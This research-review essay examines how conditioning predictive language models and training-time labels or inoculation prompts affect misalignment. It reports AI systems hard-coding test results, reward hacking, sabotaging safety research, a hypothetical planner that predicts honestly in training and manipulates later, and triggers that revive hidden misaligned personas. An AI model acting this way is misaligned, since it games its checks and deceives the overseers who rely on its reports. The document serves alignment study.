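The most useful measurement would be how many nats it takes to switch a pretrained model into behavior that careful people would practically never show, such as an agent deleting its own audit log. Researchers can compute a language model's exact probability for any text, so they can score such behavior without waiting for it to appear in samples. Scoring one text isn't enough, because the same behavior can take many forms, and the one that takes the fewest nats may be hard to guess. RL with a fixed KL limit, as in the teacher experiment, can search for that form.

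Researchers could measure this divergence in familiar and unfamiliar situations and for models of increasing size. The theorem predicts that more data will hardly raise it for simple behavior in unprecedented situations. If it stayed near 10 or 20 nats, large pretrained models would be poor priors for any agent whose training allows that much total divergence. If it rose to hundreds of nats and kept rising with scale, the theorem would matter much less in practice.

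Real training data complicates the test because some of the people who wrote it did harmful things or described them. A cleaner test would train models on records from an artificial demonstrator that follows known rules and never takes a certain action. Researchers could then calculate an agent's divergence from the demonstrator as well as from the model, and introduce events that the records don't contain. They could repeat the test, with the same reward and limit on divergence, using an ensemble that takes the lowest probability any of its models assigns to each action. This would show whether pessimism helps and how often it leads the agent to ask for help. If an agent could reach the forbidden action with little divergence from the model, that would be decisive evidence against the prior. Failure to find such a route would be weaker evidence in the prior's favor, since a stronger optimizer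 might still find one.

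## What a predictor infers from an improbable condition

A prior can be harmless in ordinary use and still produce harmful text under an unusual condition. Suppose someone gives a language model the heading "A correct proof of the conjecture, published next year" and has it write the rest. The heading leaves the author open. If a human team would publish such a text with probability 0.1% and an AI system with probability 1%, and there is no other possible source, Bayes' rule gives

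p(AI author given the text) = 1% / (1% + 0.1%) = 91%

In about ten of every eleven samples, the model will therefore continue the text as an AI system would, even if the user wanted the work of a human mathematician. Return-conditioned models have a related problem when operators request a return that few logged runs earned. The hidden explanation for those returns is luck, whereas here it is an author who may have aims of their own. The author's aims matter little for a proof, which readers can check, but much more for a plan or advice.

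### Predicting people at their best

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a model of the world combined with a model of the "camera", the data-collection process that turns the world into training text. A prompt acts as an observation through this camera, and the model infers what kind of world would have produced it. An operator can condition only on observations, so they can condition on a picture of a diamond in a vault but not on the diamond being there.

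What a model infers from an improbable condition depends on what else it has learned. One example is a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while one trained on text showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

They propose describing situations in which people do excellent work, then reading what the model predicts those people would write. Their main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution existed, which is probably how most documents with that title would continue. When the heading presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research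 group, the model wrote as if presenting a solution. The output doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. They don't expect the method to work for anything beyond what some group of people could conceivably produce without AI.

### How a stronger request changes the author

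Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show that, as AI improves, a predictor given the same request for outstanding work becomes more likely to infer that an AI produced it. The best explanation for an exceptionally strong game was two exceptional human players in 1990 and a computer by 2022.

A predictor conditioned on a complete solution to alignment appearing within a year might give the highest probability to a dangerous explanation, that a misaligned AI published a false solution to manipulate its readers. This could happen even if the training data contains no such AI and the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. That researcher's advice would be unsafe to follow even though their abilities are only human.

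Stronger requests make this worse. Suppose the predictor puts the probability at 0.01% that a malign AI already exists and can make the world match any description.

| Chance that the condition arises in an ordinary way | Posterior probability of the malign AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 91% |

The earlier bound, p(harm) / p(success), is exact here if we count the malign AI as the harm, because that AI always meets the condition.

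A stronger request adds this risk even when the model can't do better work. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest trying less and less probable conditions, measuring the quality of the results, and stopping when quality stops improving.

They also raise an objection to their own proposal. Predicting the future is safe only if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist, in which case the future was probably going to be safe anyway. They answer that the predicted researchers only have to find a solution, not put it into practice, so the prediction can be useful even if the predicted world goes badly. They cite an analysis by Lucassen and colleagues in which conditioning on a good development can do much better than waiting for it, provided the predictor assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign AI already existing.

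### Remedies and their weak points

One remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is less likely. Suppose the prompt for the proof also includes news that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories. The predictor gives this disaster a prior probability of 2%, and the disaster reduces an AI system's chance of producing the proof from 1% to 0.01%. Suppose also a 0.001% chance that a malign AI already exists and can fake both the proof and the news.

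| Author | Without the disaster | With the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 9% | 63% |
| Ordinary AI system | 91% | 6% |
| Malign AI that already exists | 0.1% | 31% |

The disaster makes a human author seven times as likely and the malign AI more than 300 times as likely. Each added detail makes the whole description less likely to arise honestly, while an AI that can fake anything fits every description equally well. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning on a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive, because people in the real world could use the research that the predicted survivors write.

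Developers could instead train only on data from before powerful AI existed, which lowers the probability the model initially assigns to a malign AI. This discards a lot of useful data and limits what operators can ask for. If developers keep the recent data and describe a past that differs from it, the model may treat the description as fiction or as evidence of manipulation.

Another option is to remove AI-written text from the training data so that the model might learn never to predict an AI author. The filter would have to be extremely good, since any AI text that gets through would teach the model that the data can include AI authors. Researchers also don't understand well how a model generalizes from the way its data was collected. Even a perfect filter might not help, because a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants.

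Splitting a project into many short tasks leaves less time in each predicted world for a new AI to appear. But operators can't safely feed the results of one prediction into the next, because a year's research appearing overnight is even less likely than a year's research appearing in a year. Each sample also adds risk. If each sample independently has a 1% chance of predicting a malign AI, the chance that at least one of 100 samples does so is 63%. The total risk grows more slowly if malign predictions tend to occur in the same sets of samples.

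Operators might accept an AI author but condition on AI companies having adopted a reliable alignment method. They would then need to know which method to describe. If the model assigns that method almost no chance of working, reports of its success will mainly raise the probability of mistakes or deception. Operators could also ask the model how best to condition it. Human researchers are more likely to answer that question than to solve alignment, so a human author is more plausible. The operators would still need a reason to trust the answer.

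Accepting only proofs that a computer can check makes the author's motives matter less. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to help little, because few of the outputs people want can be written as proofs, and the checking process may be flawed. The remaining remedy, asking for less, is the most dependable, but it gives up any ability the model has beyond what people could do.

None of these remedies deals with what Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture, in which a predictor assigns substantial probability to its data coming from a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could then influence the predictions by deciding what happens in it. Describing the world differently doesn't help, because a simulation could match any description. Hubinger and colleagues think solving this would require a model that considers only physical data-collection processes, and probably tools for inspecting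 the model's internals to confirm that it does.

### When an AI author is the ordinary explanation

In 2023, an AI system that solved famous open problems was still hypothetical. AI has now solved several such problems and writes much new text, so an AI author is an ordinary explanation for a new proof of a hard conjecture.

This makes it harder to get a human author, but it also makes a remarkable result less suspicious, because a more likely harmless explanation lowers the probability of a malign one. Suppose again that a malign AI able to fake anything has a prior probability of 0.01%. When ordinary AI systems had a 1% chance of producing the proof and people had a 0.1% chance, the posterior probability of the malign AI was 0.9%. If the chance for ordinary AI systems rises to 50%, that posterior probability falls to 0.02%.

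Remedies that depend on excluding AI have become less practical, because there is more AI text to filter out and a world without advanced AI contradicts more of the data. Checking proofs by computer is more useful when AI systems produce important proofs, but it doesn't help with advice or plans. Their safety now depends partly on how trustworthy existing AI systems are, since a predictor may well continue a text as one of those systems would.

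### Whether fine-tuning leaves a conditioned predictor

Most people use fine-tuned models rather than bare predictors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on a reward that reflects people's ratings. Hubinger and colleagues' RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that the result is still a predictor, now with a built-in condition such as "a helpful assistant wrote this". If the hypothesis is true, developers can make the model safer by choosing the condition well. But training may instead turn the model into an agent that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal, and changing the condition might not stop it from pursuing that goal.

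As pure algebra, the hypothesis has almost no content, because we can nearly always divide a fine-tuned model's probabilities by the original model's and call the ratio the likelihood of some event. The hypothesis becomes meaningful only if the original model already represents that event and the fine-tuned model behaves in unfamiliar situations as we would expect given that event.

The best theoretical support is Korbak and colleagues' result that the optimum of KL-regularized RL is a Bayesian posterior. Training also starts from a predictor, which may make it easier to end with one. But developers often use weak KL penalties or replace the prior partway through training, so the result may not apply to their models.

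Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which the hypothesis could fail. A model that predicts people must represent how people plan, and RL could give this planning machinery direct control of the output and discard the rest of the predictor. Alternatively, the right condition could be so complicated that training would more easily find a simple goal combined with an ability to work out what raters want. Fine-tuned models produce less varied output, which is mild evidence against the hypothesis, since an exact posterior would keep more of the variety. Even if the hypothesis is true, high ratings fit the condition "an AI pretending to be helpful wrote this" as well as they fit "a helpful AI wrote this".

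Two later experiments are relevant but don't settle the question. In Song and Zhu's experiment, the exponential formula fit fairly well, as it would if the model were conditioning, but the model had few options to choose from. Sinha and colleagues found RL-trained models that weren't misled by planted errors. These models may have stopped predicting text, or they may still be predicting it, conditioned on an author who gets the right answer whatever came before.

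Hubinger and colleagues propose checking whether, for everything a fine-tuned model can do, some prompt makes the original model do the same. A stricter test would choose the prompt using familiar tasks and then compare the two models on unfamiliar ones. If they kept behaving alike, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. If the fine-tuned model instead kept finding new ways to earn reward that no author described in a prompt would use, it would be better to treat it as an agent.

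### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI that is a predictor from the start and stays one. This system, called Scientist AI, has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer given a question and its context. It would help with research, including on how to build safer AI, and serve as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems.

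The design is meant to avoid reward-driven goals by keeping the consequences of answers out of training. The system learns from a fixed dataset, and the single best solution to its training objective is the correct conditional probabilities. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that if training never rewards a model for a particular outcome, it gives the model no incentive to change its predictions to bring that outcome about. LawZero is the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the idea.

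*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed later work and presents a formal safety case. An ordinary language model learns what people write, including their mistakes and lies. The safety case requires training data that distinguishes "the author wrote that the proof is correct" from "the proof is correct". The predictor has to estimate whether a claim is true as part of explaining why somebody made it.

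This would help with the proof from next year. An operator could ask for the probability that the proof is correct, or that an AI wrote it, without reading the proof itself. The system should still assign a 91% probability to an AI author, since that is the correct posterior. But a manipulative author has far less opportunity to influence the operator through a single probability than through a long text.

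Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm past a set limit even with a guardrail in place:

p(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The bound comes from sorting predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the correct probabilities. Before training, the share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss is at most R, and training multiplies that share by at most C. Averaging over the levels shows that the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a billion.

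The theorem is simple, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues suggest that R is tiny, using the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before serious harm resulted. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. But if the model had a 1% chance of generally underestimating harm that builds up slowly, this one flaw could cause all the errors, and the chance would be about 1%. Shared flaws seem likely in a neural network because it uses the same parameters for every question. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that they have not formally established a small R for any specific scenario.

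The safety case also excludes misuse, hostile prompts, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It states what separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for doing so.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a different criticism. It argues that conditional probabilities record associations, and that nobody can infer the correct causal model from them without taking actions or making causal assumptions. The 2026 safety case partly answers this by including causal models among the system's hypotheses and training the system to answer questions about interventions. Records of past experiments can also supply causal evidence. But where the data fits two causal models equally well, the system's answer will depend on its prior.

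People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out its answers and feeding back the results, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio said he could have explained better how a predictor without goals helps when companies are building agents. In the short term, he wants to use it to improve the guardrails around those agents.

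The guardrail in the 2026 paper withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. But small increases can add up. If each of 1,000 permitted answers raised the log-odds by 0.01, and the effects accumulated, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of a series of answers as a separate condition that developers must check.

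### Predictions that change their own outcome

A published prediction can make itself true. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30%, because depositors stay calm. A forecast of 30% or more causes a run on the bank, which then has a 99.9% chance of failing. A published forecast of either 2% or 99.9% would therefore be accurate.

A predictor that chose its forecast to minimize its own error would forecast a 99.9% chance of failure and so cause the run. The usual measure of error, the average of -ln(probability given to what happened), is 0.008 for that forecast and 0.098 for the forecast of 2%, because failure is nearly certain after a run. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this incentive in general, since it favors predictable outcomes whether or not they are good. Human judgment may not prevent the run, because each depositor who sees the forecast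 does best to withdraw, although all of them would be better off if nobody did.

It is less clear whether training would produce such a predictor. In an online debate, one participant argued that the best model of difficult data might be a general planner that predicts honestly during training and manipulates outcomes later. Another replied that an early, imperfect version would sometimes mistake training for real use and give worse predictions, so training would remove the tendency before it became dangerous. The reply is plausible for gradual learning from fixed data, but it doesn't rule out a planner that never makes that mistake.

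The 2025 Scientist AI proposal has the AI predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. For the bank, this gives 2%. A forum critic objected that such predictions will be less accurate because people will act on them. This is true in some cases. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, and this cuts the real chance from 90% to 10%. A forecast that leaves out its own effect will be 90%, but once it is published, the real chance will be 10%.

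The 2026 safety case looks for a forecast q that remains correct after its release:

q = p(outcome given do(publish q))

Both bank forecasts satisfy this condition. Ordinary software around the predictor then chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. This choice steers the outcome, but people can see how. No forecast satisfies the condition for the traffic jam. The closest is 50%, which is 40 percentage points too low.

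Bengio and colleagues also define a symmetry that an honest predictor should have. If we swap futures that are equally probable under the prior, the predictor's answers should change only to match the swap. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, partly in response to the forecasts. The symmetry rules out some hidden goals, such as always steering the number toward 5, because the mirror image would steer toward -5. It doesn't rule out steering toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

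Hubinger and colleagues consider having people commit to ignore a prediction whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then conditioning on that result. The prediction then has no direct effect in the world it describes. But other AI systems might still anticipate the prediction and react to it, and the predictor could take an improbable random number as evidence that somebody has tampered with the generator. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the condition probably has to exclude all powerful AI, not just malign AI.

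### Pursued errors and explained errors

A delivery log can contain false entries, as in the earlier parcel example. An agent rewarded for entries may learn to create false ones. However, a predictor conditioned on a single entry will usually infer that somebody delivered a parcel, because most entries record real deliveries.

The predictor might be conditioned on a log showing that one driver delivered 10,000 parcels in an hour. If a software fault would produce such a log with probability one in 1,000, and a real breakthrough in logistics with probability one in a million, the posterior probability of a fault is 99.9%. If the operators then ask for the driver's methods, the predictor will mostly produce text from a world where the software is broken. Its inference is correct and isn't an attempt to exploit the log, but the operators had a different explanation in mind. This differs from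 incoherence, where a predictor misjudges its own later choices.

These errors need different checks. To find a wrong reward, developers can inspect the highest-scoring outputs and search for exploits. If the model explains a condition wrongly, the text may still look excellent, so it is more useful to measure how probable the model considers a human expert, an AI system, a novelist or a faulty record as the source before anyone reads the text. Adding details to the description can exclude some of these sources, but it also makes the condition less probable. Fine-tuning can combine the two errors, because a flawed reward may select a condition that nobody intended, such as an author who wants the rater's approval.

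## Training language models with labels for good and bad behavior

A heading such as "A correct proof, published next year" affects a model's output only through what the model already associates with it. Developers can instead add labels to the training text, so that the model learns directly what follows each label, and then supply the label they want when they use the model.

### Labels throughout pretraining

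In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained language models on labeled text from the start. They used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence, or each line of code, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then generated text by prompting the model with the "good" marker. This method, called conditional training, is the text counterpart of training a return-conditioned model.

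The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, which is very small by current standards. The researchers measured general ability mainly by how far each model's output diverged from a much larger model's.

| Method | Treatment of bad text | Result compared with ordinary pretraining |
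|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels it | Large improvement, with the best overall trade-off against ability |
| Filtering | Drops documents with low average scores | Large improvement, but the biggest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers its probability | Large improvement on offensive text, slight on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Weights each sentence by exp(reward/temperature) | Slight improvement, with a marked loss of ability |

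Conditional training cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, but filtering outperformed it on a test of writing working code.

Reward-weighted regression did poorly, even though with unlimited data it would reach the same exponential posterior as KL-regularized RL. Conditional training instead targets hard conditioning on "good". The gap between the two methods may come from how the networks trained or from the temperatures tried, rather than from the difference in targets.

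Because most text is labeled "good", the bound p(harm) / p(success) is tight here, and conditioning on that label barely raises the frequency of the scorer's mistakes. If 5% of sentences are offensive, and the scorer labels every clean sentence and a tenth of the offensive ones "good", the mislabeled sentences make up 0.5% of all text and 0.52% of the text labeled "good".

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback could be introduced later in pretraining. They took ordinary models partway through pretraining and used feedback only for the remaining text. On personal details, where lower scores are better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The researchers then used another language model to search for prompts that would bring out personal details. The search took ten rounds to make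 the model trained with labels throughout as bad as a late-trained model was after one round. However, the search made progress against every method.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Two teams independently developed inoculation prompting in 2025. It needs only a description of the bad behavior, whereas conditional training needs a label for every sentence. Developers add a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts and leave it out when they use the model.

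Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the result of the one visible test. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than after ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four prompts tried, it did better than before training, although the training data contained no honest solutions.

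The other three datasets taught a model to rate restaurants higher whenever a review mentioned ambiance, to agree with a user's arithmetic, and to write persuasive but abusive replies. Inoculation generally beat a simpler method that trains on ordinary prompts and asks for good behavior only when the model is used. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write C#, worked much worse. Wording could also matter a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

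Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the method can separate two habits that always occur together in the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

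They also tested it against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misbehavior on unrelated topics on three datasets, though the models still wrote insecure code.

### Why the request helps

Suppose a Bayesian learner sees an assistant cheat and considers two explanations. The assistant could be a habitual cheat, which cheats 90% of the time whatever the instructions, or an obedient assistant, which cheats 90% of the time when asked to and 1% of the time otherwise. The learner starts with a prior of 1% on the habitual cheat and 99% on the obedient assistant. If the assistant cheated without being asked, the probability that it is a habitual cheat rises to 48%. If it was asked to cheat, the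 probability stays at 1%, because cheating is equally likely under both explanations.

If the request is so weak that the obedient assistant would comply only half the time, ten examples raise the probability of the habitual cheat to 78%.

Tan and colleagues describe something similar in network training, though training isn't literally this calculation. The prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behavior in general. To test this, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish. A matching prompt for a character who writes in capitals had a weaker effect.

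Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a formula:

change in the behavior without the prompt = k × (level in the training data - level the prompt already elicits)

Here k is the share of the change under the prompt that carries over when the prompt is gone. The formula assumes that training brings the model exactly to the level in the data. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time before training, the data cheats 90% of the time and k is 0.8. (With a neutral prompt, k is 1 because training and use are the same.)

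| Training prompt | Cheating it elicits before training | Cheating without it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 90% |
| Weak request | 30% | 58% |
| Strong request | 80% | 18% |
| Request that elicits more than the data shows | 95% | 6% |

In four of the five cases tested, prompts that elicited more of the bad behavior before training inoculated better, as the theory predicts, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained Qwen 2 model did not cheat when prompted to, so the formula predicts no benefit, but inoculation still worked.

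The formula also predicts that a request that brings out a good trait along with the bad one will inoculate against both. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful and empathetic replies, using prompts that requested playfulness, it failed to learn either trait.

A competing explanation is that the model ties everything it learns to the training prompt, whatever the prompt says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even fixed, arbitrary prompts can stop learned habits from appearing elsewhere. Varying the wording restored the wanted trait but also some of the unwanted one. This explanation probably accounts for only part of the effect, because requests for the bad trait did better than placebo prompts in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*. In that paper, a strong request reduced emergent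 misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from around 7% to 0.2-0.3%.

### Results in reinforcement learning

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL also reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. They then trained models with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. These models still cheated, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that their broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train Claude.

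Attempts to repeat this on open models have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got their models to cheat reliably, but broader misalignment appeared inconsistently. They found no measurable benefit from inoculation, but this result is hard to interpret because there was often little misalignment to prevent.

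Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a 0-to-1 misalignment scale, while those that learned to cheat with inoculation scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

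Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the message before RL, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favorably of cheating and defended this view in debate. But after RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. Similar documents worked when they linked cheating to particular ethical stances, a connection the model didn't already have. The documents that described cheating as helpful seem to have failed to override the model's existing link between cheating and bad character. A model's stated agreement with a condition is therefore poor evidence that the condition will govern what it learns later.

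### Where the separation leaks

Korbak and colleagues trained their models on a lot of text that followed the "good" marker. When every training example instead includes the inoculation prompt, the model's behavior in normal use, without the prompt, is an extrapolation. Bayes' rule can't predict that behavior, because the distribution of answers with the prompt doesn't determine the distribution without it.

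Dubiński and colleagues found that the extrapolation can fail in unexpected ways. One dataset contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. A model trained on it without inoculation said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually reduced this rate to nearly zero, but giving the trained model the same instruction raised it to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona in some models. In models inoculated against insecure code, a request to be truth-seeking could bring back broad misalignment.

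The leak is smaller when the model is trained on answers it would have given under the prompt. When the inoculation prompt was present, GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. Including written reasoning also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% in an experiment without reasoning and 3.1% with it. Anthropic's RL used both the model's own output and written reasoning, which may partly explain why it worked so well. But neither removed the problem, and training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B.

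Researchers are starting to predict and reduce these leaks. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the bad behavior more strongly when the model's internal activity is closer to what the training prompt produces. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a removable set of weights trained to produce the bad behavior, and reports fewer unexpected triggers.

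A model can also learn an unintended label. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python text. The code format had become a label for bad behavior. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed the misalignment.

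### Clean examples and wrong labels

If the problem is that the model never sees good behavior without a request for the bad trait, developers can add examples of it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data in which 95% of examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one and 5% showed only the wanted trait. They repeated the clean examples to make up a quarter of the training data and paired them with varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait. The other examples kept the request. Compared with ordinary inoculation, this reduced leakage in all six setups and preserved more of the wanted trait on average.

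This brings back the need for labels. Labeling bad examples as clean substantially increased leakage, but putting a request for bad behavior before a clean example did little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an example should treat it as bad. The researchers introduced these mistakes at random, whereas a real classifier might keep missing the same subtle type of bad behavior.

Models trained this way can also still behave badly when asked. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this effect by using clean answers in some of the training examples that contained the request. Using them in half of those examples roughly halved the bad behavior under that prompt. They also trained models to misbehave mainly when the request came with a password, which a company could strip from users' messages.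 They didn't systematically search for other prompts that might get around the password.

Labels are sometimes used to control access to a model's knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a special token to mark knowledge that could be used for good or harm, so that developers can later make access to it depend on the token.

Suppressing a bad answer doesn't always produce a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a math test designed to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

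### Flaws that nobody has named

A delivery robot rewarded for parcels listed as delivered may learn to leave them in the elevator. If its training instructions say that only the listing counts, the robot is following instructions when it does this. In normal use, the instructions ask for delivery to the desk, so the robot has less reason to cheat. The reward is still wrong, but it does less harm because the training instructions describe what it rewards.

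The same reward might also favor forcing fire doors without anyone noticing. The instruction about listings doesn't elicit door-forcing, so by Wichers and colleagues' formula it wouldn't protect against learning that behavior. They acknowledge that developers have to know about the bad behavior beforehand. If developers can detect every case, they could also correct the reward or remove the examples. Inoculation is therefore most useful for a flaw that people can describe but can't easily eliminate.

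It is still unclear how precise the description must be. Tan and colleagues blocked a hidden trigger by mentioning only "an unusual token", without identifying the token or the examples that contained it. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked in Anthropic's RL, while fine-tuning on fixed answers needed quite specific ones. A plausible reason is that in RL the model writes each cheating answer after reading a prompt that permits cheating, so the prompt already makes that answer fairly likely. An answer from another source may remain unlikely unless the prompt describes it closely.

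*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests using labels that name the type of evaluation instead of the flaw. The model learns how behavior differs between these types, and developers then request the behavior associated with a stronger evaluation. This might help with flaws that only a better evaluator would notice, but so far the evidence comes from only two small experiments.

### The comparison that is still missing

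No published experiment seems to have directly compared labels, inoculation and KL-regularized RL on the same flawed reward. Korbak and colleagues tried RL with KL penalties after ordinary pretraining, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the method or their tuning was at fault. Golechha and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that their models learned to cheat at most of the strengths they tried, but they didn't compare those runs with labeled or inoculated runs that had moved equally far from the prior.

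A fair test would start every method from the same model and give it the same data and computing power. The reward would have two flaws, and the researchers training the models would know about only one. They would compare conditional training, RL at several KL penalties, and the same RL with a prompt naming the known flaw, at equal performance on the intended task. Independent judges would then count how often each model exploited each flaw, under ordinary prompts and under prompts that resembled or contradicted the training labels.

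If the labeled and inoculated models did better only on the known flaw, conditioning would mainly be a way to use what developers already know about their reward. If they also did better on the unknown flaw, conditioning would offer some protection against flaws developers haven't found. If a KL penalty did as well on both flaws and left no prompts that made the model exploit them again, it would be the better choice.
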